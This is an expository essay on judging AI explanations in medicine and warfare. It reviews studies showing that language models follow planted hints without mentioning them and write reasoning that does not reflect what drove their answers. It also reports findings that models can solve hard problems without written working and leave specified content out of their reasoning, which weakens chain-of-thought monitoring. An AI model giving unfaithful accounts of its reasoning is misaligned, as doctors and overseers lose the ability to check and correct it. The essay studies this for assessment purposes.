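*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

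A model may follow such a hint because its developers trained it to trust what users say, so the test may exaggerate how easily a stray remark would mislead it. The model's failure to mention the hint is more serious. A doctor who knows that the model deferred to the referral letter can check the letter. But if the explanation presents the letter's conclusion as the model's own reading of the symptoms, the doctor may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

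In another experiment, each model had to list up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The models may have used more of the quotations than this suggests, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If fever and low oxygen are each enough for admission, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even for a model that uses both. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps affect the answer. They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers.

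A larger study changed the facts themselves. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, took questions from four medical test sets and altered a detail, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", "mild" into "severe", or a child into an old person. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. Across 11 models with public weights, the results were:

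| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

When "acute" mountain sickness became "chronic" in one question, for instance, the model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

Many of the answers counted in the headline 72.9% were acceptable. Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The fault is in the reasoning, which should at least have included the fact that the fever was gone. A model could also take a detail into account without mentioning it, which would inflate the figure. The 16.6% is harder to excuse, because the answer changed and the doctor would not find the reason in the text. The clinicians also examined 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were clinically harmful.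 In one, the model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after the patient's age or sex was changed.

In two further experiments with similar results, the models mostly did not need their written reasoning to answer the questions. Deleting or altering steps in it made almost no difference to most models' accuracy, and most of the nine models that also answered without it did about as well or better.

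The models in this study were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions, and the results might differ for a triage nurse's free-text notes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It also describes MamaBench, a test set that uses pairs of cases in which a single difference changes the correct diagnosis. That design would suit triage well. If the only difference between two patients is a falling blood pressure, the model's verdict should change and its written reasoning should give the blood pressure as the reason.

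### What the inside of the network can add

All these tests infer the cause of an answer from the model's behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked for it inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced which internal features led to the output. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92. In parallel, another worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

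When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but the trace showed that the model had used a different one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had learned to add through a separate process.

An assessor who believed this mistaken explanation would expect the model to add 20-digit numbers just as reliably, because the schoolbook method works for numbers of any length. The trace gives the assessor a reason to test that first.

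Unlike the hint test, tracing can reveal a cause that nobody thought to plant or list. Researchers can also suppress an internal feature and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts. But in 2025 it took them hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an admission note may have thousands. They also traced a more readable substitute for parts of the network, which captured only some of what the original did. As with LIME, the assessor would therefore have to ask whether the trace is faithful. The vendor would also have to give access to the model's internals.

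*A rubric landscape* found no clinical study that compares a model's internal reasoning with its written reasoning. For now, an assessor could use a trace to investigate a specific suspicion, such as that a model relies on the patient's postcode. The assessor could not use it to certify a product's explanations in general.

### Hard problems without written reasoning

Language models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's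 GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

A month earlier, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without writing when the underlying network predicts text better, and that some changes to its design have the same effect. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers improve text prediction to make models more capable, so the trend will probably continue.

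This matters for triage because an experienced nurse often takes only a few minutes to assess a patient. Times for mathematics problems do not carry over directly to medicine, but a model that can solve 40-minute mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning may well be able to sort patients without using the paragraph it writes. The model may still have used that paragraph, but nobody can assume that it needed to.

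An assessor can measure this for a particular product by running it on a few hundred past patients, with and without written reasoning, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts hardly differ, the reasoning may play no part in producing them. If accuracy drops sharply without the reasoning, the text probably contributed to the verdicts. A third run, with meaningless filler of the same length in place of the reasoning, is also useful because a longer text gives the network more computation before it answers, whatever the words are.

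Wang and colleagues also measured how well models follow instructions about what their written reasoning should contain, and found that some common kinds of training can improve this ability. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But a hospital's supplier does give its model instructions. If they include "do not mention cost", the narrative may leave out cost even where it affected the recommendation, so an assessor should ask to read the instructions.

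### When the argument can stand on its own

The research group METR has a good reply to much of this. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the hint tests. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in the text at face value, but its experiments suggest that the text may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

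This is because most planted cues are very easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning. If the cue is a long calculation whose result gives the letter, a model that cannot do the calculation in one go has to write out the steps, which the examiner can then read. Tests on models from several companies fit this explanation. The models often followed simple cues without saying so, but they did this with complex cues hardly more often than chance would predict. The medical results also fit, since most of those models could answer the exam questions without writing out any reasoning.

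Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without it. The text may be a real record of the work when a model plans how to move 40 patients between five hospitals with different equipment and staff, but it may not be when the model judges whether one patient is urgent. The AISI figures show that the boundary between these two kinds of task is moving, so an assessor who found in 2025 that a model needed its written reasoning would have to check again with each new model.

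A second reply is that a reader can judge an argument on its merits, whether or not it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Mathematicians accept a machine-checked proof without asking how its author thought of it. Similarly, Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, but point out that it may still help a reader check the answer.

The schoolbook explanation for the sum of 36 and 59 was false as an account of how the model found the answer, but it proves that the answer is 95. A drug dose can be checked in the same way. If a model recommends 270 mg of paracetamol for a child because the child weighs 18 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kg, a nurse can check the weight, the dose in the hospital's formulary and the multiplication. If all three are right, how the model reached its recommendation makes no difference to the child.

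This works only when the reader can check every step, when the steps are enough to establish the conclusion, and when the reader has time. Most life-and-death decisions fail at least one of these conditions:

| Use | Can the argument stand on its own? |
|---|---|
| Calculating a drug dose | Yes, if someone checks the inputs and the arithmetic |
| Suggesting a rare diagnosis for a stable patient | Mostly, because a specialist can order a test to confirm it |
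| Checking a planned target against a list of protected buildings | Yes for that question, if the list is current and there are hours to spare |
| Sending a pneumonia patient home tonight | Only in part, because the doctor can check the facts but not how much weight each deserves |
| Sorting patients in a crowded emergency department | No, because nobody has time to check |
| Identifying a vehicle in drone footage | No, unless another source confirms what the vehicle is |
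| Searching thousands of notes for overlooked patients | Only for those the model flags, because the others come with no argument |

The pneumonia case is the most deceptive of these. "Normal blood pressure, stable, able to take tablets" is a sensible argument for sending someone home, and every fact in it may be true. But a doctor could argue just as sensibly for keeping the same patient because of age, fast breathing and a history of asthma. When both decisions are defensible, a good argument for one doesn't show why the model chose it. The reason might be a consultant's remark or the patient's sex. A doctor reading a single argument would find nothing wrong. The hospital could find the influence only by changing that factor in many records and running the model again.

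After a death, the family and the coroner want to know what led to the decision. A good argument for sending the patient home might show that the decision was reasonable on the facts available, which matters for blame. It would not show whether the model relied on that argument, or whether the hospital should expect the same mistake with the next patient. To find out, an investigator would need to rerun the case, changing one fact at a time, which requires the original input, the exact version of the model and its settings.

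## Testing whether people can use the explanation

A doctor can read a faithful explanation and still send the wrong patient home, because she misunderstands it or because it sounds so sensible that she stops checking. An assessor can find out whether an explanation leads to such mistakes only by giving it to the people who will use it and measuring what they do. The table lists the available tests from weakest to strongest.

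| Task for the user | Example from pneumonia care | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | "Will the software call this new patient low-risk?" | Whether the user would notice a bad output |
| Predict how the output changes with the input | "Would it still call her low-risk without the asthma?" | The same |
| Spot a wrong output | "Should you overrule it for this patient?" | Whether the user would manage this on a busy night |
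| Make better final decisions under real time pressure | Staff decide at ward speed, some with the explanation and some without | Whether other staff in other places would do as well |

Predicting what a model will do and judging whether its decisions are right are different skills. A doctor might correctly predict that the model will send asthmatics home without recognizing the mistake.

### Predicting what the model will do

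Slack and colleagues gave people the complete model and asked them to work out its outputs by hand. Doctors rarely have the complete model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead tested whether explanations of some cases help people predict a model's outputs in others. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

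In the basic test, participants studied 16 cases with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case with its output and predicted what the output would be after the researchers changed some details. They did this first without an explanation and then with one.

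Assessors should copy two of the precautions. The explained cases were different from those in the basic test, because a LIME explanation displays the network's output and would give away the answer. The network was also wrong in half the test cases, so nobody could do well just by working out the right answer and assuming the network gave it too.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in the basic test and 63% after changes to the input. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that shows a similar past case raised it by 9.5 points on changed inputs. None of the remaining three methods clearly helped, including one that combined the other four. But the margins of error were around 9 points either way, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The two gains are also less certain than they look, because the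 paper reports 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance even if no explanation helped anyone.

An explanation that gives only a sufficient reason for a decision doesn't help people predict what the model will do when that reason is absent. For example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new version, and only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted that the output would turn negative. Similarly, a doctor who is told that "asthma and normal blood pressure were enough" can't work out from this what the software would do with a patient who has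 no asthma.

### A clear model and a missed error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression. The regression had either two variables or eight, and people either could or could not see its weights. For all but one unusual apartment, everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was displayed.

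In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions with an average error of $132,000. With the weights hidden, the average error was $206,000 for the two-variable model and $239,000 for the eight-variable one. People who could see all eight weights had the largest average error, $261,000. These results fit the usual belief that small models with visible weights are easiest to predict, but they also mean that showing people the weights of a larger model can make it harder to predict.

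The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The regression model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see that weight on their screens gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not. For another unusual apartment, whose sale price was known, people without a model made smaller errors than people with one.

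In later experiments, people who could see the weights no longer did worse when they had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model's. The difference also disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the people who saw the weights had done worse because they had too much to take in and overlooked the odd layout. They may also have started from the model's price and not adjusted it enough.

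The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a chest physician might well notice that a model gives asthma a strange weight. But a hospital could easily try both remedies. Doctors could record their own judgement before seeing the software's output, and the software could flag patients who differ from those in its training data.

### Clinicians and biased models

The best-known medical test is a randomised trial. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it.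 For three of the six, the researchers used a model deliberately trained to be biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The biased model's heat maps highlighted features of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so anyone who understood them could see the fault.

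Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| | AI output alone | AI output with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, and the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of them, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out that heat maps help, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians worse off than if they had ignored the software.

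A heat map is also a weak form of explanation. It shows which parts of the image influenced the model, and the clinician has to infer from highlighted bones that the model relied on old age. A sentence such as "this patient's age raised the score" might have worked better, but the trial did not test one. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

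The result weakens an assumption behind the FDA's independent-review test, which is that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too much. Software that reads X-rays would not be exempt even if it passed that test.

### Trials since 2025

More recent estimates are more precise but not much more encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People who had AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the predictions alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the predictions, where 50% would mean no effect.

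Even that may overstate the advantage. It was 0.05 in the studies with the soundest methods, which could have been chance, and 0.28 in the weakest studies. The type of explanation made no reliable difference, whether it listed the main factors, gave similar examples or described what would change the result. Haag measured only accuracy on classification tasks, so explanations may have other benefits, such as helping people learn.

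The medical evidence is similar. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to be statistically reliable.

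Explanations can help when they contain something the user doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the practical value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and applies this to two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any information to what the readers and the AI's prediction already provided. The paper suggests first running a pilot without explanations to find out what users are missing. By that reasoning, a doctor who has just measured a patient's blood pressure would gain little from being told it is normal, but could gain a great deal from being told that asthma *lowered* the score.

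Two experiments are relevant to military use. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gave 320 people recruited online a language model's predictions of strangers' incomes or students' grades. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. The explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy, but they made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations also slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

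Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier tasks, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials on those tasks, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

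Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the civilians took part three years earlier, and the study could not establish the cause. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Cadets were shown no explanation, but they were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source advising them had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing.

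Neither experiment tested officers reading a reason and deciding within the five seconds that ARI proposes. The cadets worked to a deadline but saw no explanations. The Army laboratory did provide explanations, but its participants were civilians and had no time limit.

### Over-reliance and why ratings miss it

Over-reliance means following a system when its output is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by making a wrong output seem well founded. *Knowing (Not) to Know* lists other ways research has found that explanations can backfire, including confirmatory thinking, in which people look for support for what they already believe.

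A single accuracy figure can hide the problem. Suppose a doctor uses software on 100 patients, and it is right about 90 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right output | 80 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Rejects a wrong output | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 86 | 89 |

With the explanation she makes three more right decisions, but she follows seven wrong outputs instead of four. If rejecting a right output only keeps a patient in hospital for an extra night, while following a wrong one sends home someone who then dies, the explanation has made her more dangerous to patients even though she is right more often. An assessor should therefore ask separately how often users reject right outputs and how often they follow wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat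 screening* reports a favourable result, but the trial could not detect over-reliance because, as the researchers acknowledge, it tested only cases in which the advice was correct.

Warnings may reduce the problem. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* concluded from three experiments that warnings about AI mistakes protect people who classify tissue samples with a biased system. The disease and the samples were fictitious, so a hospital would still need to test its own warning on its own staff.

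Vendors often report how satisfied users are, which is much easier to measure than whether they can use the explanation. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings did not predict whether participants got the answer right. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly help anyone.

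Trust is no better as a measure. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found that people trust AI systems moderately more when the systems are more explainable. More trust helps only if the system deserves it. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial would have done better to trust the biased model less. Ratings are still useful for learning whether a screen is confusing or takes too long to read.

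### Different readers need different tests

A trial with doctors shows nothing about whether a patient or an accident investigator could use the same explanation. Menon, Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, compare explanations of AI with informed consent, the process by which doctors tell patients about a treatment and its risks. Doctors give colleagues more technical detail than they give patients, and the paper recommends several targeted explanations instead of a single comprehensive one. Each needs its own test:

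| Reader | What they need to know | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a doctor, pilot or officer | Whether to follow this output now | Mix wrong outputs with right ones and have the operator decide at working speed |
| Affected person | What the decision rested on and what they can do about it | Put a wrong entry in a sample record and see whether they spot and challenge it |
| Investigator | What led to this output, and whether it could happen again | Give several investigators a case with a known cause and count how many find it |
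| Engineer | Which part of the model is faulty | Hide a fault in a copy of the model and see whether they find it |

The pneumonia patient's doctor might need to know only that the model rated the patient low risk because of asthma, and would have rated the same patient high risk without it. The engineer needs to know how the model rates all patients with asthma, and the investigator needs to be able to rerun the case.

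Patients are the hardest group to explain a model's decisions to. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) cites estimates that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. More technical detail can make patients give up and defer to the doctor. She suggests telling them what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are, then checking after the appointment whether they can answer questions about these points. A patient who learns that the software is unreliable for people with asthma can ask for a second opinion without knowing anything about the model's weights. That would be more useful to the patient than a correct account of the calculation, but an assessor should still check that the simple explanation agrees with the one given to the engineer.

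### How many planted errors to use

An assessor can measure over-reliance directly by mixing outputs known to be wrong with correct ones, without telling anyone which are which, and counting how many of the wrong ones users reject.

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its doctors catch at least 90% of wrong outputs. If they caught exactly 90%, their chance of catching all *n* planted errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 errors and 0.047 for 29. Doctors who catch 90% or fewer would therefore have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 out of 29, so that result shows, with 95% confidence, that the doctors catch at least 90%.

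Allowing one miss raises the required number to 46, of which the doctors must catch 45. The table also gives the chance that doctors who are better than the target would pass.

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance of passing if they really catch 95% | Chance of passing if they really catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

The 29-error test is the cheapest, but most doctors who catch 95% of errors would fail it, even though they comfortably meet the target. A vendor with a good product would do better to pay for a larger test.

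The assessor has to choose the size of the test before starting. If the doctors missed one error out of 29 and the assessor then added 17 more errors and accepted 45 out of 46, doctors who catch exactly 90% of errors would have two chances to pass. Their overall chance of passing would rise from 4.7% to about 7.2%.

The calculation treats each planted error as an independent draw from the errors that the software will make in use. That assumption can fail in several ways:

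- **The errors may be too easy.** Doctors who catch 29 absurd outputs, such as a low-risk rating for a patient in shock, have shown little about plausible ones.
- **The results may not be independent.** If one doctor reviews all 29 errors, the result describes that doctor. If 29 doctors review one each, it describes the group's average, and a few of them may still be dangerous. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied ten sonographers and stress how much clinicians differ in trust, reliance and performance.
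- **Errors may be more frequent in the test than on the ward.** People who meet an error in every third case stay alert. If the software is wrong once in 50 cases, a realistic test with 29 errors needs about 1,450 cases.

The correct outputs in the mix also matter, because a doctor who rejected every output would catch all 29 errors. To find out whether the explanation improves the doctors' judgments, the assessor needs a second group of doctors who see the same outputs without it.

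Testers can also plant the error in the explanation and leave the output alone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses with help from AI. In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions so that the explanation made no sense, without telling the clinicians. Clinicians who don't react to a scrambled explanation are probably not using it. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, because even a perfect score would show only that clinicians notice at least 74% of such faults.

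Assessors can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of. Before Caruana's team read the asthma rule, they had no reason to test whether doctors would catch it. Assessors can reduce this problem by planting recorded mistakes from the software rather than invented ones, and by repeating the test with new mistakes as hospitals report them.

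## Setting the pass mark and reaching a verdict

After running these tests, an assessor still has to decide how good the results must be. Existing laws do not settle whether it is enough, for example, for an explanation to match the model in 93 of 100 cases and for staff to catch 60% of planted errors. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed four rules. People could use only models they can read, hold a model to the same standard as a human expert, require more as the possible harm grows, or require proof that the system works instead of explanations.

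### Use only interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation can never match a black box on every input, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own workings are the explanation.

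This rule would have a serious drawback if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls this accuracy gap a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, and the company keeps its formula secret. A program called CORELS produced a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Longer forms also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

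Readable models can also improve accuracy over time. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) also recommends highly interpretable models for life-critical uses, partly so that people can appeal decisions. Every system makes some wrong decisions, and people cannot argue against a decision if they don't know how the system reached it.

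An equally accurate readable model may not exist. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour readable models where developers can build them, but point out that this is hard to do with images, text, genetic data and full health records. Rudin wrote in 2018, before the language models that now read admission notes existed, that she had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

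Rudin's proposals are milder than her paper's title. The first would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A slightly more accurate black box would still be allowed. Rudin accepts that even this rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help. Her second proposal would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This takes little effort, and an assessor could ask for it today.

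### Ask what people ask of human experts

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to. A company then could not avoid explaining a decision by handing it to software, and nobody would have to pay for explanations that the law does not require of people.

They find that society usually demands an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, when somebody can act on the answer, and when there is reason to suspect a mistake. The demand also depends on whether the explanation is worth the time it takes. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly do not, because they make fewer errors and their time is worth more.

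Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many proposed rules for AI set a double standard. They cite a House of Lords committee, which wrote in 2018 that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life was unacceptable unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". No person could meet that standard if it meant revealing the process inside the brain. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts, rules and aims, and isn't expected to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues want software to explain its decisions at the same level. They fear a stricter rule would keep accurate systems out of medicine and other fields that could gain the most from them.

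For the pneumonia patient, an explanation at this level might be "low risk because of the asthma, and high risk without it". Any of the five models could meet the standard with that sentence, provided it was true.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) agree that software should be compared with real doctors, who often rely on rules of thumb when time is short. But they see a difference in responsibility, because a doctor chooses a rule of thumb and can abandon it and order another test. The doctor often has no such choice when software supplies the finding on which a diagnosis rests. *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making* therefore concludes that software may deserve a higher standard than doctors, and that regulators should apply it during certification, much as they do for medicines. Doctors and patients would receive something like a package leaflet listing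 the software's tested accuracy and known risks. Kempt and colleagues would certify only software that can claim to outperform people.

The weakness of the human standard is that giving reasons is only one of the checks on a human expert. A doctor has had years of supervised training, works beside colleagues who may notice odd decisions, and can lose her licence. Software that gives reasons as well as she does still lacks these other checks. Its errors also affect more people, because a model that is wrong about asthma endangers patients in every hospital that installs it, not just one doctor's patients.

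The standard may also be too low, because a model's explanations could be as good as a person's and still mislead. An examiner who can rerun the model has little reason to accept such explanations.

### Ask for more where mistakes are worse

Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, propose minimum standards that depend on the needs and risks of each clinical situation. Doctors and patients must be able to understand what the output means for the patient's care, but the explanation does not have to be exhaustive. Explanations cost money and sometimes reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to require the most explanation where a mistake cannot be undone. Software that recommends withdrawing treatment would need far more explanation than software that decides whom to remind about an appointment, which would need almost none.

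The seriousness of the setting can be a poor guide to whether a system needs explaining, though. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Lives depend on these calls, but Robbins argues that the software needs no explanation because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before. This holds only if operators keep listening as carefully as they did without the software. An operator who assumes that no alert means no arrest could miss a case she would previously have caught.

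A philosophical objection from 2026 is that the need for an explanation depends on what a tool is supposed to help people know, not on the risk. Sepsis can kill, but a sepsis alarm may only have to bring a nurse to the bedside, which it can do without giving reasons. Software for investigating a harmless but persistent rash may be useless without reasons, because the doctor wants to know the cause.

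High stakes also make accuracy more valuable. If the readable model misses more dying patients than the black box, the irreversibility of death is a reason to prefer the readable model, because its decisions can be explained, but also a reason to prefer the black box, because it misses fewer patients. An assessor can use this rule about stakes to decide which systems to examine most closely, but not to choose between two dangerous systems.

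### Validate the system and justify its use

The remaining rule doesn't require an explanation of the model, only evidence that using it does good. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, quotes a well-known version by the philosopher Alex John London. Medicine often lacks a theory of why a treatment works, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He argues that where the causes of disease are unknown, preferring explainable tools to accurate ones can leave diseases undiagnosed and expose patients to unnecessary tests.

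Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. People trust medicines largely because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

But a reliable system can still be wrong to use. Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue in which 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health are ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is in position 57. Explaining the calculation perfectly would not make his position fair. They think he should also receive a moral justification for how the system distributes benefits and harms. The five-year cap in the UK's liver score drew a similar objection.

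They compare this with an appeal court, where the judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave without trying to find out what really led him to his decision. The comparison works for deciding whether one judgment should stand. But a hospital also has to know whether its software will repeat a mistake, and that depends on what actually produced the output.

Robbins agrees that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and not on the system making it, but he is stricter and would not let machine learning make any decision that needs one. He argues that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that this person could write them into an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know the right considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. For example, doctors could agree that age, breathing and blood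 pressure matter in pneumonia and still need data to work out how many points to give each.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) turn the idea into a policy by asking whether each system is valid (reliable and consistent) and whether people can explain it.

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The ideal, but often limited to simpler models or lower stakes | Usable, with rules on accountability and liability |
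| Not yet valid | Suitable for controlled trials, not for high-stakes use | The most dangerous kind, which regulators may have to ban |

Independent bodies would test high-risk systems before and after release. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel warn that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy. They would still require explanations where the burden is reasonable and the benefit is significant.

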